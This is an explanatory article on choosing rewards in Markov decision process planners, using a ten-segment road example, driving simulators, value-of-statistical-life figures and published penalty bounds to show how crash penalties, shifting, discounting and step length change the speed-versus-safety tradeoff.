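# Choosing state rewards that trade speed against safety in Markov decision process planners

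## How a planner turns state rewards into behaviour

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty. It has been used since the 1950s, and engineers now use it to plan for robots, vehicles and aircraft. The designer describes what can happen and assigns numbers, called rewards, to the situations that may arise. A planner, the algorithm that solves the model, then computes the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. If a vehicle should arrive soon and also avoid crashing, the planner trades one goal against the other only by adding up the rewards. The rewards therefore determine how much danger the vehicle will accept to save a minute, even if the designer didn't choose them with that tradeoff in mind.

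### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to record any history that affects what happens next. For example, if hot brakes make a crash more likely, the state must include brake temperature.

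In this example, a vehicle must cross ten road segments. On each segment, driving fast takes 1 step and has a crash probability of 0.001, while driving slowly takes 2 steps and has a crash probability of 0.0001. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arrival gives 0. A crash ends the run and gives −C, where C is a penalty the designer must choose. A vehicle that crashes still receives −1 for every step of that segment. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

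A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. With two options on each of ten segments, the vehicle has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Without a crash, the return is −10 for a fast crossing and −20 for a slow one. Because crashes happen by chance, the same policy can produce different returns, so the planner compares policies by their expected (average) return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

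The designer sets each state's reward, but a state's value also includes the rewards expected afterwards. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *The Value Iteration Algorithm* show the difference with a small grid in which every ordinary square has a reward of −0.04, one exit gives +1 and another gives −1. Under the best policy, the square beside the good exit has a value of 0.918 and the corner square beside the bad exit has a value of 0.388, although both have the same reward of −0.04.

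### Solving it by hand

Listing all policies and comparing them soon becomes hopeless. The way round this is the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A state's value is what its best action yields on average, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and the unknown values appear on both sides. Value iteration solves the equations by starting with a guess for each value, such as zero, and repeatedly using the right-hand side to compute new values until they stop changing.

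A teaching example from the University of Washington is small enough to work through on paper. A robot car is Cool, Warm or Overheated, and can drive Slow for a reward of 1 or Fast for a reward of 2. When Cool, Slow keeps it Cool, and Fast leaves it Cool or Warm with equal chance. When Warm, Slow leaves it Cool or Warm with equal chance, but Fast overheats it for certain, which gives −10 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sweeps go like this:

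| Sweep | Cool, Slow | Cool, Fast | Warm, Slow | Warm, Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −10 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.35 | 2.35 | −10 |
| 3 | 4.015 | 4.565 | 3.565 | −10 |
| Limit | 14.95 | 15.5 | 14.5 | −10 |

The planner uses the larger number for each state in the next sweep. In the second sweep, for instance, Fast from Cool is worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 3.35. The best policy, Fast when Cool and Slow when Warm, already appears after one sweep, though the values need 48 sweeps to come within 0.1 of their limits.

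The −10 penalty for overheating hardly matters in this example, because overheating also forfeits all later reward, which is worth 14.5 from Warm. The car would still slow down if the designer set the penalty to zero.

The same equations work without discounting, provided the run ends. One of the exercises in aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions* has three states: state 1 gives −1 per step, state 2 gives −2, and state 3 gives 0 and ends the run. From state 1 or 2, action *a* moves to the other of the pair with probability 0.8, and action *b* reaches state 3 with probability 0.1; otherwise the state stays the same. In state 1, repeating *b* until it works takes ten steps on average, so the value is −10. Doing the same in state 2 gives −20. Using *a* to reach state 1 first takes 1.25 steps on average at −2 each, which brings the total to −12.5 when added to state 1's −10. The best policy is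 therefore to use *a* in state 2 and *b* in state 1. A policy that uses *a* in both states never reaches state 3, so its return falls without limit.

### Where the reward attaches

The Bellman equation above lets the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, but designers often use a simpler form. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012), for example, uses R(s), the immediate reward for being in state s. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, compares this form with R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′). With R(s), a designer can assign value only to the states that a run visits. With R(s, a), the designer can also favour one action over another in a given state. With R(s, a, s′), the designer can penalise braking only when it ends in a skid.

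Batra proves that these differences are real by considering someone who knows the optimal actions for every possible reward of a given form and wants to infer the transition probabilities. With R(s, a, s′), the actions determine the probabilities for every state that offers a choice. With R(s, a), a family of models fits the same actions, and with R(s) the ambiguity is wider still. For a designer, this means that two environments can have different optimal actions under some reward on actions but the same optimal actions under every reward on states.

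The designer can avoid that limit by changing the states. aimacode sets the conversion from action-dependent rewards to state rewards as an exercise. One way is to insert, for every state and action, an in-between state that means "has just chosen *a* in *s*", and to give that state the reward R(s, a). Each original step becomes two, so the discount factor per step becomes √γ. The road example needs fewer added states. It can use ten states for the starts of the segments, ten for the halfway points that only a slow vehicle passes through, one for a crash and one for arrival. The reward is −1 in each of the twenty road states, −C in the crash state and 0 on arrival. A slow vehicle then receives −1 twice per segment, even though no reward is defined in terms of speed.

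The same technique handles rewards that depend on the past. If a vehicle should earn a reward only for its first delivery, the state must record whether it has already made one. The 2012 comparison of solution methods covers planners that automatically convert a problem with rewards on whole histories into an ordinary MDP with an extended state space. The extended MDP needs more memory and computing time, since every fact added to the state multiplies the number of states.

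A designer can also convert R(s, a, s′) to R(s, a) by averaging over the possible next states. For fast driving, this gives −1 − 0.001C per segment. The optimal policy stays the same because expected return depends only on these averages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this kind of redistribution among the changes that preserve optimal policies. But the averaged reward includes the crash probability, 0.001. If engineers find that the true probability on a wet road is 0.002, they have to correct the averaged reward but not a penalty on the crash state. That seems a good reason to attach the penalty to the harm itself.

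Averaging also hides the spread of outcomes, since a guaranteed loss of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 have the same average. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this by enlarging the state instead. For any given policy, its construction produces a process with rewards on states alone and the same sequence of returns as the original, which is useful to a designer who cares about more than the average.

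### Planners and learners

A planner receives the transition probabilities and rewards before it starts, whereas a reinforcement learner must discover both by acting and observing the results. For example, the learner discovers the penalty for a crash by crashing, so careful designers train it in a simulator.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a planner that takes a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties, large for a near collision and small for an alert to the pilots. The model may need as many as 10 million states. The algorithm starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards one time step at a time, computing the best action in each state from the penalties already computed for the next step. Although the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe,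 the computation takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer.

A learner may behave badly because it had too little experience, had none in the states that matter, or generalised poorly from the states it visited. An exact planner has none of these problems. If the road vehicle speeds where its designer would have slowed down, either C is smaller than the harm the designer had in mind, or the model is wrong about the crash probabilities or leaves out something that affects them. Better optimisation will not help, and if the reward is wrong, it makes the planner more reliable at finding the wrong policy.

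Kochenderfer and colleagues divide continuous positions and speeds into discrete boxes before solving, so their exact solution to the discrete problem only approximates a solution to the continuous one. We can reasonably attribute that error to the model rather than the solver. For problems too large to solve in full, planners rely on sampling and partial search, so the solver may also introduce error.

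### What rescaling changes

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number k multiplies every return, and every average of returns, by k, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also includes positive scaling among the changes that preserve optimal policies. For the road vehicle, −1 per step with −C for a crash is the same problem as −10 per step with −10C for a crash. Only the ratio of the crash penalty to the per-step penalty matters, so a reader can't interpret a crash penalty of 1,000 without knowing the per-step penalty.

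A small change to one reward, with the rest fixed, often leaves the planner's behaviour the same, but changes it abruptly if the reward crosses a threshold. The University of Washington slides show the optimal policies in a grid world for step rewards of −0.01, −0.03, −0.4 and −2.0, and an aimacode exercise is to find every threshold at which the best policy in such a grid changes. The thresholds exist because, according to the exercise's hint, the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward. Without discounting, the slope of the line is the expected number of steps. The planner picks the policy with the highest line, so its choice changes only when another line crosses above.

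Unlike scaling, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when runs end at different times. It leaves the policy unchanged when every run goes on forever, since a shift of c then adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, or when all runs have the same fixed length. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes an appendix lemma stating that neither scaling nor shifting affects the optimal policy. The lemma fails for runs that end at different times because its proof sketch, which shifts all action values by the same constant, doesn't account for them.

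Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the best policy, as the robot car shows. Subtracting 3 makes the rewards −2 for Slow, −1 for Fast and −13 for overheating, with the differences between them unchanged. But a car that drives forever loses an extra 3 at every step, or 30 in total after discounting, while a car that overheats at once loses the extra 3 only once. From Warm, the value of the old careful policy falls from 14.5 to −15.5, while the value of overheating at once falls only from −10 to −13. The best policy is now to drive Fast in both states until the engine overheats, because every step has a negative reward and overheating is the quickest way to end the losses.

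In the road example, the same mistake can have the opposite effect. Adding 2 to each step reward changes it from −1 to +1, so a crash-free slow crossing earns 20 and a fast one earns 10. The vehicle then earns more by taking longer, even if C is zero. A negative step reward encourages early arrival, and a designer who shifts the scale to make the numbers look friendlier may remove that incentive.

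Scaling, though, is free, so the designer can hold the step reward at −1 and put the whole conflict between speed and safety into C. Write Vₙ for the best achievable value with n segments still to cross, and V₀ = 0 for arrival. The Bellman equation for the road is then

Vₙ = max { −1 − 0.001C + 0.999 Vₙ₋₁ , −2 − 0.0001C + 0.9999 Vₙ₋₁ }

where the first entry is the value of driving the next segment fast and the second the value of driving it slowly.

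## A penalty as a price for harm

The road equation is easiest to solve backwards, from the last segment. Write V′ for the value of the road that remains after the current segment. Subtracting the value of driving fast from the value of driving slowly leaves 0.0009 × (C + V′) − 1, so the vehicle should slow down when

0.0009 × (C + V′) > 1

Slow driving lowers the crash probability by 0.0009 and takes one extra step. On the last segment, V′ is 0, so slow driving is better once C exceeds 1 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,111. Earlier in the trip, V′ is negative because the remaining steps incur penalties, so the threshold is higher. It rises by a little over 2 for each segment still to come, reaching about 1,130 on the first of the ten.

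| C | Best policy | Steps without a crash | Crashes per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fast on all ten segments | 10 | 996 |
| 1,120 | Fast on the first five, slow on the last five | 15 | 549 |
| 1,200 | Slow on all ten segments | 20 | 100 |

With C = 1,000, the sum C + V′ never exceeds 1,000, so the vehicle drives fast on every segment. With C = 1,200, even nine remaining segments, worth −19.1 together, leave 1,180.9, which is well above 1,111, so the vehicle drives slowly. In the middle row, where C = 1,120, the choice depends on how many segments remain. Four remaining slow segments are worth −8.45, which leaves 1,111.55, just enough for the vehicle to slow down. Five are worth −10.56, which leaves 1,109.44, and it drives fast.

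### Steps per crash

C is the maximum number of extra steps the planner will take to prevent one crash on average. With C = 1,000, it will take up to 1,000 extra steps per crash prevented, which is equivalent to accepting an extra crash probability of up to 1/1,000 to save one step. The road requires about 1,111 extra steps per crash prevented, whatever the value of C, so the planner chooses safety only if C is higher than that.

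The same tradeoff gives an indifference point, the probability of harm at which a risky policy and a safe alternative have equal expected reward. On the last segment, this is the slow option's crash probability of 0.0001 plus 1/C, which is 0.0011 for C = 1,000 and about 0.00093 for C = 1,200. Fast driving has a crash probability of 0.001, so it has the higher expected reward at C = 1,000 but the lower one at C = 1,200.

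Near the threshold, the planner chooses between policies with almost equal values. With C = 1,120, the value is −21.08 for the mixed policy, −21.10 for driving fast throughout and −21.11 for driving slowly throughout. These values differ by only a few hundredths of a step, but the fast policy crashes ten times as often as the slow one. A designer therefore can't infer from the planner's choice that the chosen policy scores much higher under the reward function than the others.

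### How the end of a run changes the price

Under the mixed policy, the vehicle takes more risk in the first half. This is odd because every segment has the same crash probabilities and the designer gave every crash the same penalty.

A crash ends the run, and with it the −1 per step. A crash on the first segment carries a penalty of 1,120 but avoids about 19 in step penalties over the nine remaining segments, for a net loss of 1,101. A crash on the last segment avoids no further step penalties, so the net loss is the full 1,120. Ending the run at a crash therefore makes early crashes count as less serious, even though the designer never decided that they are.

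One repair is to set the crash reward to −C + V′, so that it also counts the rest of the journey, which the passengers still have to make. The threshold is then 1,111 on every segment. Omitting the rest of the journey raises the thresholds, but a reward for arrival lowers them. If arrival gave 20 instead of 0, a crash would forfeit that 20, and every threshold would fall by about 20.

### Driving rewards as price lists

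Designers of driving simulators often write the reward as a weight times speed minus a weight times collision. The documentation of highway-env, an open-source set of simulated driving tasks, gives this version in highway-env's *Rewards*:

R = a · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the vehicle's speed, and the collision term is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise. A step at top speed earns a, a step at minimum speed earns nothing, and a collision subtracts b, so it takes b/a steps at top speed to offset one collision. If a = 1, b = 10, and driving at minimum speed never causes a collision, the planner prefers top speed as long as the collision probability is below 0.1 per step, a threshold few designers would choose if asked directly.

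The formula contains no term for keeping a safe distance. The highway-env developers left it out on purpose, because avoiding collisions already requires a vehicle to keep its distance from a car ahead that might brake. If the collision penalty is too low, though, the vehicle will follow too closely.

MetaDrive, another driving simulator, has a longer list of reward terms. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the vehicle by default earns 1 per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed, and 10 for arriving. A crash gives −5 and ends the run, so the vehicle also loses everything it would have earned later. Ignoring the speed bonus and discounting, a crash at the start of a 500-metre road lowers the total reward by 515, and a crash 20 metres from the end lowers it by 35. The loss shrinks towards the end of the road, whereas in the road example it grows,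 and again no one chose the pattern.

MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic gives the same default penalty of 1 for hitting a person, hitting an object such as a cone, and touching a continuous lane line. Users can change these defaults, and MetaDrive also reports crashes as a separate cost. But anyone who trains or plans with the default reward accepts equal penalties for all three events.

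### Pricing the harm in money

To justify a value of C, a designer has to express delay and harm in the same unit. Transport economists have long used money for this, through the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021).

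To see where the number comes from, suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate such amounts mostly from wages, since employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. For the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), economists identified 15 wage studies that used a national census of fatal workplace injuries. They dropped six, two for implausibly high results and the rest because of a crude risk measure, a narrow occupational group or the lack of an overall estimate. The other nine averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes.

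Injuries count as fractions of a death. A minor injury is 0.003 of the VSL, a serious one 0.105 and a critical one 0.593.

An exchange rate between time and deaths also requires a price for time. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) includes an example of a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and where seven people have died in ten years. A bridge would save about $403,000 of travel time a year at $21.80 per person-hour, and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million a year at $13.7 million each. Dividing the price of a death by the price of a person-hour gives an exchange rate of about 628,000 person-hours per death.

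If a step in the road vehicle example lasts one minute and the vehicle carries one person, the threshold of 1,111 steps is 18.5 hours, worth about $404 at these prices. A designer who sets C at 1,000 values a crash at about $360, roughly the cost of a dented door. C should be about 113,000 if every crash caused one minor injury, and nearly 38 million if every crash killed one person. Either of these last two values makes the vehicle drive slowly throughout.

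Governments don't always act on the official price. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 2.5 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35%. The states that adopted it saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, a fifth of the hours per life in the railway example. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat this as an upper bound on the VSL, since those states must have valued the hours more than the lives. The inference holds only if legislators foresaw the deaths, which seems a lot to assume.

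### Objections to the money price

Some of the objections concern measurement. *Value of Statistical Life*, a review of earlier reviews, notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values a statistical life at $11.2 million, with a 90% interval from $1.8 million to $26.9 million, and that the wage studies behind the transport department's figure date from 1997 to 2003. Viscusi found in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* that the published estimates are a biased selection, and put the corrected mean at $8.1 million. The bias was much greater among results that analysts had picked as the best from each study. This is a problem for the transport department's figure, because its economists generally used the result that each study's authors seemed to prefer.

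Other critics object to willingness to pay itself. *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* (Courard-Hauri and Lauer, 2015) points out that it rises with income, so using it directly would value rich people's lives more highly. The transport department avoids this by using one national figure for everyone. The philosopher John Broome raises a deeper objection in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*. He argues that adding up willingness to pay without weighting it for income relies on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. He says economists discredited this criterion 70 years ago, and that comparisons of people's wellbeing are unavoidable.

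The legal scholar Sunstein grants much of this. He thinks welfare is what matters and that inquiring into it directly would be better in principle. But such inquiries are hard in practice, so he thinks regulators should generally rely on cost-benefit analysis and depart from it only in compelling cases.

Age is another point of dispute. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued the lives of under-18s at twice those of adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday.

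In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considered past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Viscusi told Newsday that this amounts to valuing those lives at zero, which he called "unprecedented". Likewise, an MDP designer who leaves a harm out of the reward because its price is uncertain has set C to zero for that harm.

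For the road vehicle, most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Even at $1.8 million per death, the low end of the EPA's interval, slow driving is right if more than about one crash in 4,500 kills someone. The official figures show that 1,111 and 1,130 are both far too low for a crash that injures people, though they are too rough to distinguish between the two.

One limitation does apply to planners. The transport department assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, and warns that this fails for larger risks, once the payment becomes a substantial part of someone's income. Being willing to pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death doesn't mean that someone would accept $10 million to die. Expected return multiplies C by the probability of a crash, whether that is one in a million or close to 1, so the planner applies a price for small risks even when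 it chooses an action that is almost certain to cause a collision.

### The blocked lane

Suppose an obstacle blocks the only lane. The vehicle can wait, with a reward of −1 per step, or drive into the obstacle, which gives a reward of −C and ends the run. If the obstacle has probability q of clearing on each step, the expected wait is 1/q steps. Without discounting, and ignoring the rest of the road, the planner chooses the collision once the expected wait exceeds C steps. With C = 1,120 and one-second steps, this threshold is just under 19 minutes. Including the rest of the road lowers the threshold, because a collision also avoids the penalties for driving it.

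Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use this case to show what is wrong with common driving rewards. They note that a human driver would wait for as long as the obstacle was there. They blame a safety term that penalises only the collision and ignores the risky actions before it, and they say that changing the weights may help but doesn't fully solve the problem. Their diagnosis seems incomplete, because the total penalty for waiting grows without limit while the penalty for a collision is fixed, so a long enough wait will outweigh any finite collision penalty.

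The model also leaves out that people turn round or call someone when a road stays blocked. Adding such an action with a total cost of, say, 200 steps caps the cost of waiting at 200, so any C above 200 rules out the deliberate collision. A time limit on runs also caps the cost of waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues end a run at its time limit but apply no penalty, so that the vehicle has no reason to avoid a necessary wait at a junction.

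*Reward Redesign* documents the same problem in a traffic simulation. A learning algorithm controlled one car in a line of traffic, and its reward consisted only of penalties for errors in speed and spacing and for control effort. These came to about −0.5 per step, or −2,500 over a full run of 5,000 steps. A collision carried a penalty of 1 and ended the run. Crashing at step 100 avoided about 2,450 in later penalties, so the car learned to crash early. The simulation's developer had added an emergency brake and then a filter on unsafe accelerations, but the car still crashed.

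*Reward Redesign* concludes that no fixed collision penalty is a reliable fix, because the size needed depends on the length of the run and the scale of the other rewards. A penalty above 2,500 would have removed the incentive in this task, but the paper is right to warn about maintenance, because someone would have had to recalculate the penalty whenever the run length changed.

### Discounting

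Discounting also limits the total loss from waiting. With γ = 0.99, the loss from waiting forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so any C above 100 keeps the vehicle from ramming the obstacle to escape the wait. If C is below 100, the planner still chooses the collision, but only when the expected wait is long enough. For C = 50, that means more than 99 steps. In the traffic simulation, a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the benefit of crashing to at most 50, which is still fifty times the penalty.

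But the discount applies to harm as well as delay. A penalty 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.7%. Suppose C = 1,000 and a 10-step brake check now would prevent an otherwise certain crash 500 steps later. After discounting, the penalty is 9.6 for the check and 6.6 for the crash. The planner therefore skips the check and crashes, even though it would never choose a certain crash on the next step to save 10 steps.

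Economists discount future deaths too, but at a much lower rate. The transport department's railway example discounts safety benefits by 7% a year, so a death prevented in 2037 has about 41% of the weight of one prevented in 2024. At that rate, a penalty shrinks by less than 0.001% over an hour's drive, whereas γ = 0.99 with one-second steps shrinks it by 99.3% in just over eight minutes. A discount factor that low may make the problem easier to solve, or represent a real chance that the run ends at any moment, but it can't reflect a considered judgment of how much less a crash matters if it happens later in the same trip.

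If a designer needs discounting to keep values finite, a factor closer to 1 shrinks distant penalties less. With γ = 0.9999, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 95% of its weight. But waiting forever then gives a total reward of −10,000, so the penalty must exceed 10,000 to rule out the collision in the blocked lane.

### The length of a step

Several of these numbers depend on the length of a step, which engineers usually choose to suit the simulation. Suppose someone halves the step in the road example to model the vehicle more finely, but leaves the reward at −1 per step. Fast driving now takes 2 steps per segment and slow driving takes 4, with the same crash probabilities per segment. The threshold on the last segment doubles to about 2,222. A penalty of 1,200, which used to make the vehicle drive slowly throughout, now makes it drive fast throughout, although nothing on the road has changed.

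A designer who halves the time step has to halve the reward per step and replace γ by its square root to keep the behaviour the same. If γ stays the same, the planner also becomes more short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead loses about 63% of its weight. Those 100 steps cover 100 seconds with one-second steps, but only 10 seconds with steps of a tenth of a second.

MetaDrive gives its progress reward per metre, so the total over a given road doesn't depend on the step length. Its speed bonus is 0.1 × v/v_max on each step, with a maximum speed of 80 km/h, so its total does depend on the step length. Over one kilometre with steps of a tenth of a second, the bonus adds up to 45, and halving the step doubles it to 90. The total is the same at any speed, because a slower vehicle earns less per step but takes proportionately more steps. Without discounting or a time limit, the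 bonus therefore gives no reason to drive a fixed route faster.

### Rewards for staying on the road

A common way to prevent deliberate crashes is to make every reward zero or positive, so that ending the run early can't spare the vehicle further penalties. The developer of the traffic simulation did this by rescaling the penalties to run from 0 for the worst driving to 1 for the best, with 0 for a collision. highway-env also forbids negative rewards, because they may encourage a vehicle to end the run by crashing, and by convention it rescales its rewards to between 0 and 1. Its documentation justifies the rescaling on the grounds that shifting rewards doesn't affect the optimal policy, but that isn't true when a collision ends the run, as it did for the robot car.

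The speed-and-collision formula shows how large the effect of a shift can be. With a = 1 and b = 10, rewards run from −10 to 1. Adding 10 and dividing by 11 puts them between 0 and 1, as the convention requires. A safe step then gives 1 at top speed and 0.91 at minimum speed. Before the change, the planner accepted a collision probability of up to 0.1 per step in order to drive at top speed. After it, with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the planner accepts only 0.001, a hundredth of the earlier limit, although the ratio of a to b is the same.

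That may be an improvement, but the vehicle now earns most of its reward just for still being on the road. Taken further, this produces the opposite failure, where the vehicle never sets off. Suppose the vehicle gets +1 per step and nothing for arrival, and can stand still without risk. With γ = 0.99, standing still forever is worth 100, while driving slowly to the end is worth about 18 even if the vehicle never crashes. To make the trip worthwhile, arrival has to give more than 100, plus something for the risk of a crash on the way, because arriving ends the per-step reward just as a crash does.

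Too little reward for progress has the same effect. Abouelazm and colleagues rank driving objectives by priority, an idea from earlier work that often puts progress last. They moved progress higher because a learner that gets very little reward for it may settle on never moving.

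## How large a penalty must be

A designer may want the vehicle to be as safe as its surroundings allow, whatever the rest of the reward contains. In many models, a finite crash penalty is enough to ensure this. The penalty must exceed the largest reward that a riskier policy can gain, divided by the smallest extra risk that the policy takes to gain it. On the last road segment, the gain is 1 step and the extra risk is 0.0009, which gives the threshold of 1,111. A bound that holds for every task reward must use the worst case for both numbers.

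### When actions have certain outcomes

The penalty can be smallest where each action has only one possible outcome, because harm is then either certain or avoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a bound for this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian, and moving too fast, to stop in time. The car hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and count it as unsafe, along with the collision itself. They assume that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within H steps. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a standstill.

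A violation doesn't end the run in their model. The vehicle stays in the harmful state and receives −C on every step from then on. Let all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the best possible outcome is r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

[r_max · (1 − γᴴ) − C · γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the vehicle can stay safe forever, and the worst it can then receive is r_min on every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. The unsafe action is worse if the first total is below the second, which rearranges to

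C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If the penalty exceeds this bound, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state, so an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe states.

Receiving −C on every step forever is worth −C/(1 − γ), so it has the same effect as a one-off penalty of C/(1 − γ) that ends the run. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound works out as follows:

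| Steps from unsafe action to harm (H) | C per step | Equivalent one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 0.223 | 22.3 |
| 40 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The required penalty grows with H because discounting multiplies a penalty H steps away by γᴴ. If the step length is halved but γ stays at 0.99, a car that needed 20 steps to stop now needs 40, and the one-off penalty has to rise from 22.3 to 49.5.

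With rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 1, the one-off penalty is 101, close to the 100 that stops the vehicle from ramming the obstacle in the blocked lane. It is slightly larger because the penalty here comes one step later. The bound can also be negative. With rewards between 0.9 and 1 and H = 10, it is −0.89, so the designer needs no penalty, because a vehicle that crashes already loses a large stream of rewards.

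An even simpler rule applies when there is no discounting and a run ends at the target or at the first violation. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reward α for reaching the target and a penalty λ for breaking a constraint, and weight the running costs so that their total stays below α. If λ is larger than α, a run earns more than 0 when it reaches the target without breaking a constraint and less than 0 when it breaks one, even if it reaches the target on the same step. Their theorem covers systems without noise and requires an upper limit on the running costs, which they estimate by first solving an easier version of the problem.

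Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, hitting their head on the ground. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and recalculated C after every run from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. The robots earned rewards comparable to those of rival methods and committed far fewer violations, but did not avoid them entirely. The lemma assumes the planner knows what every action does, whereas these robots had to learn a model by acting.

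Thomas and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect models, in which the planner scores each action by the worst next state its model allows. The proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over several learned models because using the worst case made the robots too cautious to explore.

Other researchers have adopted the argument. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses it to decide how far to lower the estimated value of unsafe actions when an agent learns from recorded data. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the penalty for a self-driving system in a similar way, also assuming that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps.

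### When chance plays a part

In the road problem, the bound for certain outcomes is far too low. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1, it gives a one-off penalty of 101, but slow driving becomes worthwhile only at about 1,100. With a penalty of 101, the vehicle would therefore drive fast on every segment. The lemma is sound but doesn't apply here, because slow driving can also end in a crash and so no action is safe in the sense the lemma requires.

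Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works in the presence of chance. They use no discounting and assume that every run ends, either in a safe terminal state or in an unsafe one. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible. The size of the penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

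- *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, take the state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.
- *Diameter* is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies.

If the task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than what they call the Minmax penalty:

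Minmax penalty = min { R_min , (R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability }

Their example is a chain of four states, s₀ to s₃, where s₁ is unsafe and s₃ is the goal. A parameter p sets how random the moves are. At p = 0 they are deterministic, and one action leads from s₀ straight to s₁ while the other leads through s₂ to s₃. Every move gives a reward of −1, and staying in a final state gives 0. If entering s₁ gives the same −1 as any other move, the route to s₁ returns −1 and the route to the goal returns −2, so the optimal policy heads for the unsafe state. The policy changes only when the reward for entering s₁ falls below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since the diameter is 2, the controllability is 1 and the rewards run from −1 to 0. As p rises towards 0.5, the two actions become equally likely to end safely, controllability falls to 0, and the required penalty grows without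 limit.

### Testing the theorem

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that their formula is exact, meaning that the optimal policy is safe for any reward below the Minmax penalty and unsafe for any reward above it.

A reward below the formula's value seems to guarantee safety, provided that the range of task rewards includes 0. The proof depends on this unstated condition. Suppose the designer of the chain counts only the rewards for moves, so that R_min and R_max are both −1. The formula then gives −1. A reward of −1.5 for entering s₁ is lower than that, but the route to harm still has a higher return (−1.5) than the route to the goal (−2). The original example avoids this problem only because its range includes the 0 for staying in a final state.

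The definition of controllability also needs correcting. If a robot can walk around a pond on either side without risk, the two policies are equally safe from every state, so controllability is 0 and the formula gives an infinite penalty. Excluding pairs of equally safe policies fixes this, and the argument for safety still holds.

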